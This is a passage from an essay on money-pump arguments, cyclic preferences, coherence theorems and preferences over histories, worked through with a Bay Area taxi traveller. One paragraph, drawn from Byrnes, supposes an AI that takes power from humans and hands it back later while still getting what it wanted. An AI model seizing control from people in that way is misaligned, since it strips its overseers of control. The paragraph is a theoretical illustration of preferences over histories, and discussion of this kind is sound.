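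Her utility no longer depends only on places. Two travellers could spend the same night in San Jose and get different amounts of utility from the day, because one rode there and the other was already there. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show when a sum of rewards for single steps can represent an agent's preferences. Each reward may depend on the state she leaves, her action and the state she reaches. They need an axiom called additivity, which is weaker than path-obliviousness. Additivity lets her plan each part of a journey separately and ignore the parts already fixed. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by collecting rewards, normally uses utilities of this form, so its standard model allows an agent whose best policy is to circle for ever.

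A weaker axiom still, memorylessness, requires only that an agent's comparison of two ways to continue from a state doesn't depend on how she got there. In that case each step has a reward and also a positive factor that scales up or down everything after it:

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step) × u(the rest).

Someone who wants to do exactly one lap of the Bay and then stay home in San Francisco fails even this requirement if her states are just cities. Before the lap she prefers setting off to staying, but afterwards she prefers to stay, even though her state is the same both times. To represent her preferences, we have to include a record of the lap in the state or define her utility over whole histories.

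### Ngo's test for coherent behaviour

Ngo's first definition of coherent behaviour, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, is close to the case with a fixed value for every day. Under this definition, an agent's behaviour is coherent if its choices all fit one consistent set of preferences over states and also maximise a utility function over states. The utility of each state must be a fixed value for that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there.

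An equation of this form is called a Bellman equation. It allows an agent to plan far ahead while looking only one step ahead, because the utility of the next state already includes everything that can follow from it. For the traveller, who faces no uncertainty, it can be written

U(s) = r(s) + max [U(s′) − fare from s to s′],

where r(s) is the value of a day in s, the maximum is over the cities s′ where she could be tomorrow, and staying costs nothing.

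Ngo assumes that the future is endless and that later days count as much as earlier ones. A traveller who got 10 a day for ever would then have an infinite total, so it helps to count each day by how far it falls short of 10. A day in San Francisco is then worth 0, a day in San Jose −2 and a day in Berkeley −4. The solution is:

- U(A) = 0, since she stays in San Francisco and never falls short.
- U(B) = −2 − 1 = −3, for a day in San Jose and a fare to San Francisco.
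- U(C) = −4 − 1 = −5, for a day in Berkeley and a fare to San Francisco.

In San Francisco, staying gives a utility of 0 and riding to San Jose gives −3 − 1 = −4, so a traveller who rides is not maximising this utility function.

Perhaps she has some other, stranger set of values, under which riding would be best. Ngo says that paying to go round the three cities shows incoherent preferences over states, provided she could have stayed put in each of them. A short proof confirms this for every possible set of fixed values. Let the fare cost her f. If riding on is always at least as good as staying, then

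U(B) − f ≥ U(A), U(C) − f ≥ U(B), U(A) − f ≥ U(C).

Adding the three inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves −3f ≥ 0, which is impossible if the fare f is positive. If the rides are free, the inequalities can all hold only if U(A), U(B) and U(C) are equal. The proof doesn't use the daily values r(s), so the result holds for any choice of them.

The commuter's behaviour satisfies Ngo's definition only if the state includes the day and not just the city, because U(B) on a weekend day is then a different number from U(B) on a work day, and the terms no longer cancel. The definition therefore can't distinguish the commuter from the traveller until someone decides what belongs in a state, which is one of Ngo's own complaints about it. He later added a note to the essay saying he was no longer confident the definition was useful, though he stood by the essay's general argument.

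### A theorem about final states

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider an agent that always knows what state the world is in. At each time the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the next state. Its policy specifies what it would do in every state at every time. Only the state at a final time T has value, and there is no reward along the way.

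One can then work backwards from the end. Let V[S, T] be the value of finishing in state S. The value of being in S at an earlier time t is the best value within reach one step later:

V[S, t] = max V[S′, t + 1], over the states S′ that the agent can reach next from S.

This is a Bellman equation without the term for the day's reward. A policy is optimal exactly when, at every step, the agent moves to a state with the highest value available.

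According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal because the agent's choices make no difference. The example in the post is a policy of always staying put in a world where every state is reachable at every step. An agent that stays in a state S could have gone to any other state, so for this policy to be optimal, S must be at least as good as all the others. The agent stays wherever it is, so this holds for every S, and all final states must have the same value.

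It may seem odd that staying put should come off so badly here, when it was the best policy for someone with fixed city values. But that person stayed in San Francisco because San Francisco was the best city, and she would have left Berkeley. Someone who would stay in Berkeley as readily as in San Francisco, with free taxis waiting, shows no preference between them. (If a ride costs the equivalent of 1, staying everywhere is reasonable as long as no final city beats another by more than 1.)

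The general proof relies on inconsistent choices. Suppose an agent can move to either X or Y from two different places, and would choose X from one and Y from the other. If both choices are optimal, X and Y must have equal values at that time, so the final states the agent would reach from X and from Y must also be equally good. If a chain of such equalities links every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value. Otherwise, Wentworth and Lorell group the final states that must have equal values. The agent's remaining choices rank some groups above others without any cycle, so numbering the groups consistently with this ranking gives values that differ and make the policy optimal.

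### Circling until the last day

Suppose a traveller can reach all three cities every day by free taxi, and her policy is always to ride on to the next one. On the last day, she would go from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, or from Berkeley to San Francisco, depending on where she is. For this policy to be optimal, each city must be at least as good a place to finish as the other two, so all three final values must be equal. If she has to pay for the ride, the policy isn't optimal even then, because she could stay where she is and finish somewhere just as good for free.

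Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, had already made the same argument about someone whose choices among a cookie, a pizza and a carrot form a cycle. The three must have equal value at the time of choice, though other things can still be worth more or less. A small cycle therefore makes a utility function only somewhat more trivial, and making it entirely trivial takes many overlapping cycles.

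Only the city where the traveller finishes matters. Suppose finishing in San Francisco is worth 10, San Jose 8 and Berkeley 6. On the day before the end she can reach San Francisco from anywhere, so all three cities have a value of 10 on that day, and the same is true of every earlier day. It is therefore optimal for her to circle the Bay for 99 days and go to San Francisco on the hundredth. Free wandering does no harm as long as she can still get to the best city in time. If taxis run only one way round, San Jose is two rides from San Francisco, so she has to stop wandering a little sooner. If there is a fare, circling is no longer optimal, because every unnecessary ride leaves her with less money at the end.

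A single journey may not reveal any inconsistency either. If she starts in San Francisco, makes one free lap and finishes there, someone who wanted to finish in San Francisco could have done the same. The theorem rules out the policy of always circling because of what she would do if she were in San Jose or San Francisco on the last day, but on this journey she spent the last day riding home from Berkeley.

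### Why the days in between must count for nothing

Wentworth and Lorell stress that the result depends on there being no reward before the end. If we can choose rewards for earlier steps freely, every policy is optimal for some non-trivial set of values, because we can reward the agent at each step for doing what the policy prescribes, by enough to outweigh anything that comes later. For example, the traveller who enjoys the ride could get 1 for each ride to the next city and nothing for anything else, which makes always circling the best policy.

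A reply under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* makes a similar point about tables of values. Take any table at all, assigning a number to each state at each time, and set each day's reward to

r(S, t) = V[S, t] − max V[S′, t + 1].

The table now satisfies the Bellman equation with daily rewards, however absurd its numbers are. Take the rewards away and most tables fail.

The theorem can still apply when there are a few rewards along the way. According to a reply in the discussion under the post, there has to be plenty of "empty space" where the reward is zero, and the theorem applies only to choices made there. A traveller saving for a house in San Francisco ten years from now might have a lot of this space, but the commuter has none, because she values every day in the right city for its own sake.

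The theorem also needs no exploiter or sequence of trades, which Wentworth and Lorell see as an advantage. They are answering people who say that nobody will ever try to pump them for money. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that the proof avoids these only because it assumes what a coherence theorem is supposed to derive. Money pumps are used to defend the axioms from which a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's derives a utility function, whereas this theorem assumes values over final states from the start.

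The answer was that the post assumes something is optimising a distant part of the world, describes this as maximising a utility over that part, and asks which policies could be doing it. The commenter accepted this and said the objection came from misunderstanding the post's scope. The objection is still right about what the theorem leaves unproved. The theorem can show a traveller who cares only about where she is on Sunday night that always circling does nothing to get her where she wants to be, but it gives the commuter no reason to stop caring about Monday to Saturday.

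## Can an agent with cyclic preferences avoid loss by keeping to a plan?

Suppose instead that the traveller keeps her preference cycle (B ≻ A, C ≻ B, A ≻ C). She might still hope to avoid losing money by choosing carefully when to act on these preferences.

Remembering the past could help the traveller, and it can affect her decisions in two ways. She may have preferences about the past, such as wanting to have kept a promise, in which case she ranks histories and not just states. Or she may care only about which city she is in and how much money she has, but follow a rule that refers to her earlier choices. Similarly, a gambler who wants only money may still follow a rule of going home after two losses. We can assume that the traveller is like this gambler, so the past can affect her choices only through her rule.

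### One set of preferences, five rules

In the standard pump, the driver offers three rides at 50 dollars each, and a refusal ends the offers. In the upfront pump, the dispatcher first asks the agent for 50 dollars to let her stay in San Francisco, then offers her free rides to Berkeley and San Jose, in that order.

A myopic traveller considers only the next offer, so she lets the driver take her all the way round the Bay. The dispatcher, however, gets nothing from her, because she won't pay to stay in a city she is already in, prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, and accepts the free ride to San Jose.

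A naive traveller, who picks a plan without asking whether she will keep to it, may also go all the way around the cycle with the driver. But paying the dispatcher is never an acceptable plan for her, because her options also include staying for free, so she turns him down and finishes in Berkeley or San Jose.

A traveller who uses backward induction has the opposite problem. She avoids the driver's money pump at San Jose but pays the dispatcher.

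Under self-regulation, she first asks which results she would accept if she could choose directly among all the plans now open to her. She then avoids, where she can, any option that might lead to any other result. Here she has to avoid ending up in San Francisco with less money. With the driver, she either stays at home or, if she can count on herself to stop in San Jose, rides there. With the dispatcher, she declines to pay.

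A resolute traveller adopts a plan and carries it out, even when she would have chosen differently without it. If she plans to stay in San Francisco, neither the driver nor the dispatcher gets any money.

| Rule | Standard pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | Whole lap, 150 dollars spent | San Jose, nothing spent |
| Naive choice | May make the whole lap | Berkeley or San Jose, nothing spent |
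| Backward induction | San Jose, 50 dollars spent | San Francisco, 50 dollars spent |
| Self-regulation | San Francisco for free, or San Jose for 50 dollars | Berkeley or San Jose, nothing spent |
| Resolute choice, with a plan to stay | San Francisco, nothing spent | San Francisco, nothing spent |

The upfront pump of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz works on people who look ahead, while the older pump works on people who don't. These limits don't defend the traveller's preferences if one possible situation is enough to show that they are irrational, as Gustafsson's argument assumes. But to predict whether she will lose money, we need to know her rule for choosing as well as her preferences.

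Resolute choice looks best in the table partly because of the plan the agent follows there. Because her preferences are cyclic, she has three acceptable plans for the standard pump, including one that stops in Berkeley. If she carries out that plan, she spends 100 dollars to end up in a city she likes less than the one she left.

### Refusing to buy back what she gave up

The traveller could also adopt a simple rule about the past: never accept a soured version of something you earlier gave up. Apart from that, she compares each offer with what she has. Starting with w dollars, she meets the driver:

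1. In San Francisco she has given up nothing yet. She prefers ⟨B, w − 50⟩ to ⟨A, w⟩, so she rides, and gives up ⟨A, w⟩.
2. In San Jose the driver offers ⟨C, w − 100⟩, which isn't a soured version of ⟨A, w⟩. She prefers it to ⟨B, w − 50⟩, so she rides again.
3. In Berkeley he offers ⟨A, w − 150⟩. This is San Francisco with less money than she had there before, so the rule forbids it, and she stays in Berkeley.

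She has escaped the pump, in that she hasn't paid for something she could have kept for free. But she is sitting in Berkeley having spent 100 dollars, and she could have had San Francisco for nothing. Her preferences rank the relevant states like this:

⟨A, w⟩ ≻ ⟨A, w − 150⟩ ≻ ⟨C, w − 100⟩.

By her own preferences, then, she has done worse than the traveller who let the driver take all 150 dollars.

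The rule limits her losses. If rides only ever cost her money, the rule stops her from returning to a city she has left, so in a ring of n cities she pays at most n − 1 fares. Without the rule, the driver could keep going until her money ran out. A stricter rule, against accepting anything she likes less than something she gave up, would not help her in Berkeley. She likes ⟨A, w⟩ better than either of her remaining options, so the stricter rule would forbid both going home and staying.

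She does better if she combines the original rule with foresight. She knows she would refuse the last ride, so if she went on from San Jose she would finish in Berkeley, and she would go on. Taking the first ride therefore means finishing in Berkeley with 100 dollars less. She prefers San Francisco with all her money, so she never sets out.

The combination fails against the dispatcher, however. When he asks her for 50 dollars to stay, she hasn't given anything up yet, so the rule doesn't apply. It also doesn't stop her from taking the free rides later, since neither Berkeley nor San Jose is a soured version of anything she has declined. She foresees that she would end up in Berkeley if she refused, so she pays.

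The rule therefore limits the harm the cycle can do, but does not defend the cycle. When it protects her, it does so by stopping her from acting on her preference for San Francisco over Berkeley. Someone without that preference would have no cycle and so would not need the rule.

### Self-regulation and the lottery ticket

In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2016) defended self-regulation as a way for people with cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation. Unlike the rule about buying things back, self-regulation works from the dispatcher's first offer. The traveller declines to pay because she would never choose San Francisco with 50 dollars less if she could choose directly among all the outcomes.

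But if she declines, she may end up in Berkeley, and she would rather have paid to stay. Gustafsson therefore objects that the backward-induction argument for paying applies to self-regulating people as much as to anyone else. In one of two replies that Gustafsson discusses, Ahmed points out that even if these people are irrational, they still aren't exploited. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he wants to know whether cyclic preferences are irrational. He is right for that purpose, but the reply does answer the popular version of the argument, which is that people with cyclic preferences will lose their money.

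Ahmed's other reply is that, in using foresight, the traveller should take her later choices as given and pick an option whose result she would also choose from the full list of plans. Gustafsson answers that this is basically self-regulation again, so it can't be used to support self-regulation.

John Cantwell tried to make self-regulating people lose money by giving them no safe first choice. In the traveller's version, she must first pick one of three counters. At the first she can pay for San Francisco or have Berkeley for free. At the second she can pay for Berkeley or have San Jose for free, and at the third she can pay for San Jose or have San Francisco for free. Whichever counter she picks, she pays for a city she could have had for free at another.

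Ahmed noted a weakness in this scheme, and Gustafsson accepts it. The exploiter can't tell which counter she will pick, so he may have to hand over a city in exchange for the one she already has. If she starts in San Francisco and pays for San Jose, she has bought a city she prefers.

Gustafsson avoids this with his Self-Regulation Money Pump, which uses a lottery. Suppose the traveller holds a free ticket for a draw that will send her to San Francisco, San Jose or Berkeley with equal probability. Before the draw, the dispatcher offers to leave her alone for 10 dollars. If she refuses, he will wait for the result and then offer her an exchange for 20 dollars:

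| City drawn | What he offers for 20 dollars | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | San Jose | Accept |
| San Jose | Berkeley | Accept |
| Berkeley | San Francisco | Accept |

Refusing to pay the 10 dollars therefore leaves her with an equal chance of each city and 20 dollars less. She pays because that gives her the same chances with only 10 dollars less, which is plainly better. She could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

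Self-regulation doesn't help her here. She would rather have the free ticket than either of these results, but the rule requires her to avoid such results only where she can, and both of her choices lead to one. The exploiter also takes no risk, because the agent pays before the draw and keeps the ticket she already had.

Gustafsson needs one further premise, which is hard to deny, that the traveller prefers a gamble to another that offers soured versions of the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Like the upfront pump, this pump needs only the limited form of backward induction. But a resolute traveller could still plan to refuse both offers and carry out her plan, so the argument now depends on whether she may do that.

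### The case for keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in the 1980s. The taxi rank example shows its appeal. The traveller plans to decline every offer, sticks to the plan, and keeps San Francisco and her 50 dollars. If she instead treats each offer as a fresh decision, she has to pay.

The difficulty comes at the third offer, when she can have a free ride to San Jose and prefers San Jose. David Gauthier suggested that she still has a reason to keep to the plan, because she has done better with it than she would have done with no plan. Without it, she would have paid 50 dollars at the start. By staying in San Francisco now, she gets an outcome she prefers to that one.

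Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason for adopting the plan but is no longer a reason for following it. By the third offer, the alternative has changed from paying the dispatcher to getting San Jose for free, which she prefers to what the plan gives her. He thinks it is irrational for her to choose against her preferences if they already take account of everything she cares about.

Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants to go to San Jose. In that case she has given up the cycle, and the argument against it has succeeded. Arkes and colleagues found that people don't let anyone pump them for money repeatedly, and Gustafsson gives the same reply to this finding. If people escape by revising their preferences, they have given up the preferences that the argument was meant to show are irrational.

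Or perhaps adopting the plan makes her unable to accept the ride. Gustafsson doubts this, since people who have made a plan still seem able to abandon it. If she can bind herself, as Odysseus could by being tied to the mast before he sailed past the Sirens, she has an extra option that the original problem didn't include.

Even if the option of binding herself is added, it may cost money. If it costs 60 dollars, she will prefer to pay the dispatcher his 50. If it costs 10, she will bind herself, and will still have paid to stay in San Francisco, though not to the dispatcher. Gustafsson makes the same point about a plan that changes her preferences, since changing them may also have a cost.

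Under a milder form of resolute choice, which Rabinowicz has discussed, she follows her plan unless she prefers not to. She never has to act against a preference, but this rule can't protect her from the dispatcher, because at the third offer she prefers to abandon the plan.

### May she take account of what she turned down?

A traveller who refuses the free ride because of her plan violates decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice depends only on what can still happen. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post on Gustafsson's argument, objects that even the agents with foresight in his money pumps obey this principle. An agent who remembers the earlier offers could refuse the trade that completes the pump, accept something she likes less at that moment, and end up better off.

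"Memoryless" is a little strong, because separability allows the traveller to remember everything and to use her memories, for example to predict what the dispatcher will do next. But her memories can't give her a reason to choose San Francisco over San Jose when both are still available on the same terms as before.

The economist Mark Machina argued that what can no longer happen may still matter. His example is a mother with two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. She tosses the coin, and Abigail wins. If only the remaining possibilities counted, the mother would be back where she started and would want to toss again. But it seems rational for her to give Abigail the treat.

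Gustafsson agrees that she should, but he explains it differently. The mother cares about fairness, and Abigail's getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it without one. Once the description of the outcome includes the toss, the mother can decide by looking only at what she can still bring about. This explanation fits the example well, but it also means the example can't help the traveller, who by assumption cares only about cities and money.

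Johanna Thoma raised a different problem in 2020. She distinguished two standards for judging whether people achieve their ends. The first is that a person should always bring about whatever she most prefers among the options open to her at the time. The second is that she should do well by her preferences among the options that were open to her at the start. Backward induction relies on the first standard, while the complaint that the traveller paid for something she could have had for free relies on the second. Thoma argued that neither standard supports both parts of the argument.

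Gustafsson sees no reason not to accept both standards. They never conflict for people whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and if someone's preferences force her to violate one of them, that is the irrationality he wants to expose. His answer works against a person who accepts both. But a resolute traveller accepts only the standard of the start, and meets it by staying in San Francisco for free. Someone who pays the dispatcher without regret accepts only the standard of the moment. Each is consistent by the standard she accepts, so Gustafsson has to show that each is wrong to reject the other standard.

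Resolute choice also seems to help in a case where the agent's preferences aren't cyclic. Gustafsson imagines an exploiter who makes an endless series of offers, each giving the victim more money than the last. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return everything and pay extra. Because she wants more money, she is tempted to accept each offer, and she loses money if she accepts them all. If she has foresight, she can't be rationally required to accept them all, because she would foresee the loss and refuse the first. Gustafsson tentatively recommends that she keep what she started with.

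A resolute person could decide to accept a million offers and then stop. Gustafsson objects that any number is arbitrary, so on reaching it she would have no reason to care about it and would want to go on. That may be true, but a person who stops anyway ends up far richer than one who follows his advice, and nobody thinks there is anything wrong with her preferences. Nobody will ever face an endless series of offers, but Gustafsson can't dismiss the case as unrealistic, because his own argument relies on situations that are merely possible.

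### Blaming the rule and keeping the preferences

Bales (2017), in *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, argues instead that when an agent with nontransitive preferences loses money to a money pump, we should by default condemn her way of deciding rather than her preferences. The comparison of the five rules gives this some support, because the traveller has the same preferences throughout and whether she pays depends on how she decides.

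A defender of the cycle must then offer her a better way of deciding. Myopic and naive choice fail against the driver, backward induction against the dispatcher, and self-regulation against the lottery. Only resolute choice works against all three, and it requires her to refuse San Jose while preferring it. If that is irrational, as Gustafsson believes, then every rule fails in some case, and the natural conclusion is that the preferences are at fault. If it isn't, Bales has an answer to all the pumps described so far.

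Cyclic preferences might be irrational even if the agent avoids being money-pumped. In *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, Levy (2014) describes the long-standing objections to the money-pump argument as ways of avoiding exploitation without removing the irrationality behind it. Some philosophers hoped to expose the irrationality directly with a version of the pump that isn't spread out over time. Levy argues that this version is no improvement because it faces the same objections in a new form.

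*Self-Defeating Self-Governance* (Andreou 2023) connects cyclic preferences with a kind of failure that can happen without an exploiter. A well-informed person can defeat the very values she identifies with, even though nothing alien to her guides her choices. Andreou thinks this would be puzzling if we ignored cyclic and incomplete preferences. The traveller at the taxi rank is an example, since she knows every offer in advance and acts on her own preferences each time, but still pays for what she already had.

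She could refuse San Jose without acting against any preference if she cared about keeping to her plan for its own sake. She would then prefer being in San Francisco with her plan intact to being in San Jose having abandoned it. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about this, because having made a plan does not in itself give her a reason to follow it. If she did care about it, she would no longer be ranking only cities and sums of money. She could value two visits to San Francisco differently, even with the same amount of money, because of how she came to be there.

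## What changes if the agent ranks whole histories?

If the traveller does care how she came to be in San Francisco, she no longer has a preference cycle among the cities. She now wants to go all the way round the Bay.

### A lap worth 200 dollars

Let the utility of a history be 200 for each completed lap, minus the number of dollars she spends. The driver offers his three rides at 50 dollars each, and a refusal ends the offers. She then has four possible histories:

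| History | Laps | Dollars spent | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in San Francisco | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop in San Jose | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Stop in Berkeley | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Ride all the way round | 1 | 150 | 50 |

She rides all the way round because none of her other options is better. She knows the fares in advance and would prefer to pay less, but the lap is worth more to her than the 150 dollars.

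Gustafsson's premise of unexploitability rules out paying for a soured version of what one could have kept for free. It doesn't apply to an agent who ranks whole histories. If she makes a lap and returns to San Francisco, her history includes the lap as well as the loss of money, so it isn't just a soured version of having stayed there.

Foresight has the opposite effect on her from its effect on a traveller with cyclic preferences among the cities, who makes the whole lap when short-sighted but stops in San Jose when looking ahead. If she judged each ride as though the trip would end at the next stop, she would refuse the first one, since −50 is less than 0. When she looks ahead, she sees that in Berkeley she would ride home and raise her utility from −100 to 50. Riding on from San Jose therefore leads to 50, while stopping there leaves her at −50. Setting off from San Francisco also leads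 to 50, while staying leaves her at 0, so she makes the whole lap.

She also won't pay more than a lap is worth to her. At 66 dollars a ride, the lap costs 198 dollars and she takes it, but at 67 it costs 201 and she stays at home. The dispatcher who charges 50 dollars to leave her where she is gets nothing, because paying him would give her −50 and refusing would give her 0. If taxis kept coming at 50 dollars a ride and she had 1,000 dollars, she would make six laps and stop with 100 dollars left. Her utility would have gone up by 300, though an onlooker might think somebody had cheated her of 900 dollars.

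No utility function over cities and money can represent her preferences, because histories that end in the same state can have different utilities. After one lap she is in ⟨A, w − 150⟩, and the utility of that history is 50. She would be in the same state if she had stayed at home and a thief had taken 150 dollars from her, but the utility of that history is −150 if a stolen dollar counts like a spent one. She still prefers more money to less when the rides are the same. But whether she prefers ⟨A, w⟩ to ⟨A, w − 150⟩ depends on how the money went, and the pump on cities works only if she has that preference in every case.

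Gustafsson's definitions allow for an agent who ranks whole histories. He takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so if she cares about laps, the description has to include them. His argument therefore applies to her only if her preferences over histories form a cycle. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay critical of his book, makes this a condition on the exploiter, whose offers have to match what the victim values. Someone who pays to go from city to city may want a "trajectory between cities", in which case an exploiter who thinks she wants to be in one of them has misunderstood her preferences.

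### The customer and the waiter

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point about Yudkowsky's pizza eater. The original story assumes that the eater cares which slice he ends up with. Byrnes imagines a customer who doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer places the same orders as Yudkowsky's eater and pays the same penny for each swap, but he is buying cheap entertainment, so he is doing well by his own preferences.

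Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences about future states judges a course of action by how the world is afterwards, usually long afterwards. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He adds that an agent can have both kinds at once, as people do. The traveller, for example, cares about the money she has left, which is part of her last state, and about the laps, which are not.

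### A utility function for any policy

The traveller and the restaurant customer each have a motive that one can state in a sentence. In 2018 Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that an agent can count as maximising utility without any such motive. He was arguing against the idea that theorems about coherent preferences show that a very intelligent AI must pursue goals. His construction takes four steps:

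1. Take the agent's policy, meaning a rule that names an action for every possible history so far.
2. For every history so far, h, and every action a, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy names a after h, and 0 if it names something else.
3. Add up these numbers over all the steps the agent takes.
4. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most anyone can get. An agent that departs from it gets 0 for that step.

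The policy is therefore optimal, whatever it is. Suppose the traveller's policy is to ride to San Jose on Monday, pay a stranger 20 dollars on Tuesday for no reason, and ride back on Wednesday. She scores 3 over those three days if she follows it, and at most 2 if she does anything else.

The construction needs a small repair if the agent's actions affect how long the process lasts. Suppose the policy tells the traveller to end her trip on the third day, which gives her a total of 3. If she disobeyed that day, the policy would have her travel for ten more days, and obeying it from then on would give her 2 + 0 + 10 = 12. A researcher who had published a similar construction suggested giving her 0 at every step after she first disobeys, so that disobeying on the third day gives her only 2. Shah accepted this and explained that he had been thinking of a process that never ends, where either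 version works.

The published version, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), has a more hopeful purpose, which is to prove that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, some reward function makes the system's best policies stay within H. For example, it could reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. The paper then discusses whether a model could represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise it correctly. Shah's utility function has an even more basic limitation. It is only the policy written out as a table of ones and zeros, so nobody could use it to predict what the agent will do without already knowing the policy.

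One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, which he later specified, in discussion of his argument, as a robot with a random number generator connected to its motors. If the robot breaks down on Thursday, some utility function assigns its highest value to the robot breaking down at exactly that moment. Shah finds it hard to see such a robot as having preferences at all, so he thinks it makes little sense to talk of exploiting it.

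The construction also works for the original traveller, who has a preference cycle among the cities and pays the driver 150 dollars. Some utility function gives each of her three rides a score of 1. But that function doesn't represent her preferences, because she would still rather be in San Francisco with the 150 dollars than without it, whatever route she took. Someone who defends circling by appeal to histories therefore has to say that the agent actually prefers the history with the lap.

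### Why rewards for single steps can't do the same

Shah's construction depends on letting utility vary with everything that has happened so far. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the present state and action. They considered three ways of specifying what an agent should do: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. For each, they found cases that no such reward can capture. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and detect when none does.

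Suppose a traveller in San Francisco drinks either coffee or tea on each of two mornings, and prefers having one of each, in either order, to having the same drink twice. Let c be the reward for coffee and t the reward for tea. Each mixed history gets a total of c + t, while the unmixed ones get 2c and 2t. Since c + t is the average of 2c and 2t, it can't be higher than both. So no fixed rewards for coffee and tea can represent her preference, even though it is ordinary and contains no cycle.

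If the state on the second morning includes what she drank on the first, the problem disappears. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing new states also resolves a counterexample from Abel and colleagues. The paper also describes two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Neither a reward for single steps nor a utility function over histories can make one policy worth more than the other, because both lead to the same history.

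### Ngo's second definition of coherence

Shah starts from a complete policy, but an observer usually has only a list of the agent's choices. Ngo's second definition of coherent behaviour applies to such a list. It treats each choice as a choice between lotteries over outcomes, where each outcome is a possible history of the whole universe from beginning to end. Ngo says that no set of observed choices can be incoherent under this definition.

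Any list of choices divides the possible histories into those in which the agent makes every choice on the list and those in which she makes at least one differently. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in the first group and 0 to the rest. Each choice on the list keeps her in the first group, and any alternative would put her in the second for good. An agent who makes all the listed choices therefore maximises this utility function. Risk makes no difference, because the groups depend only on what she chooses and not on what happens as a result.

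When the traveller pays for her three rides, we can conclude only that she assigns more utility to going round than to the other histories open to her. If she refuses a fourth ride on the same terms, she prefers histories with exactly three rides, and if she takes it, she prefers histories with four. Ngo points out that Yudkowsky can't have meant coherence in this sense, because Yudkowsky uses a circular journey as an example of incoherence.

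nostalgebraist, in *a confusion about preference orderings*, finds the consequence hard to accept. In a reply to a commenter, the blogger argues that a theory of preferences among complete histories would be nearly empty. Someone could want something entirely different at every moment, and the theory would find nothing wrong. Such a theory would also have little to do with real decisions, since nobody ever chooses between two complete descriptions of the rest of her life, or has ready-made preferences between them.

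The commenter answers that in practice people rank large sets of histories. Someone may prefer all the histories in which she has 100 dollars to all those in which she has 10, other things being equal, without caring what the universe was like five billion years ago. She is indifferent to nearly every detail, so we can treat many histories as one outcome. This seems a good answer to the complaint about real decisions. Answering the complaint about emptiness requires showing that preferences over histories can still break some rule.

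### A book, a song and a promise

If we ruled out preferences over histories in order to condemn the lap, we would rule out much of what people ordinarily want. Ngo gives the example of an author who hopes that someone will read her book in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world at any one time shows whether she has succeeded. In year 600, there may be no record of whether anyone read the book in year 400, or the records may be false.

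Another example, which Shah suggested to Ngo, is a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. Playing only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest would not give him what he wanted, even though his fingers, instrument and beliefs at that moment could be the same as at the end of a full performance.

Ngo thinks people who put moral duties or virtues first also care about histories more than states, and that nearly everyone thinks this way to some extent. Someone who wants to keep her promises cares about what she said last week and what she does today. She would think it worse to break a promise than to keep it, even if everyone then forgot about it.

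One could try to use records to turn these into preferences over states. In a discussion with Byrnes, a commenter imagined a logbook that records every event as it happens, so that a preference about the past becomes a preference about what the book will contain in the far future. Byrnes replied that this depends on whether anyone can tamper with the book. If the agent can, and cares only about the entries, it will forge them. If nobody can, it makes more sense to say that the agent cares about the history and uses the book to keep track of it. By this test Ngo's author cares about the history, since forging a thousand years of library stamps would not give her what she wants.

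Ngo also raises an objection from physics in a note. If the laws of nature are reversible, the exact present state of the universe contains all the information about its past, so a preference about any history is in principle a preference about its last state. He replies that what we expect of an agent shouldn't depend on physics at such a fine scale. He adds that if the objection succeeded, preferences over states would have all the same problems as preferences over histories. They would include a preference for the exact arrangement of particles that a lap leaves behind.

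Byrnes's own example comes from AI safety. He compares an AI that prefers humans to remain in control with one that prefers them to end up in control. The second could take power away from people and give it back much later, and it would still get what it wanted. The first preference is about the whole period, so a ranking of states at some later date can't express it. (Whether training would tend to remove preferences of this kind from an AI is a separate question.)

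### Three bookings in a ring

The traveller is free to want a lap, but she can still have cyclic preferences among histories. Before she leaves for the weekend, she considers three itineraries. All of them start in San Francisco on Saturday morning, end there on Sunday night and cost the same:

- L, the full lap through San Jose and Berkeley
- J, to San Jose and straight back
- K, to Berkeley and straight back

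She prefers J to L, K to J, and L to K, each by more than 20 dollars. She has booked L, and each change costs 20 dollars. Before leaving home, she pays to change to J, then to K, then back to L. She now has the itinerary she started with and 60 dollars less.

If she prefers L without the charges to L with them, a utility function would have to satisfy

u(L, 0) < u(J, 20) < u(K, 40) < u(L, 60) < u(L, 0),

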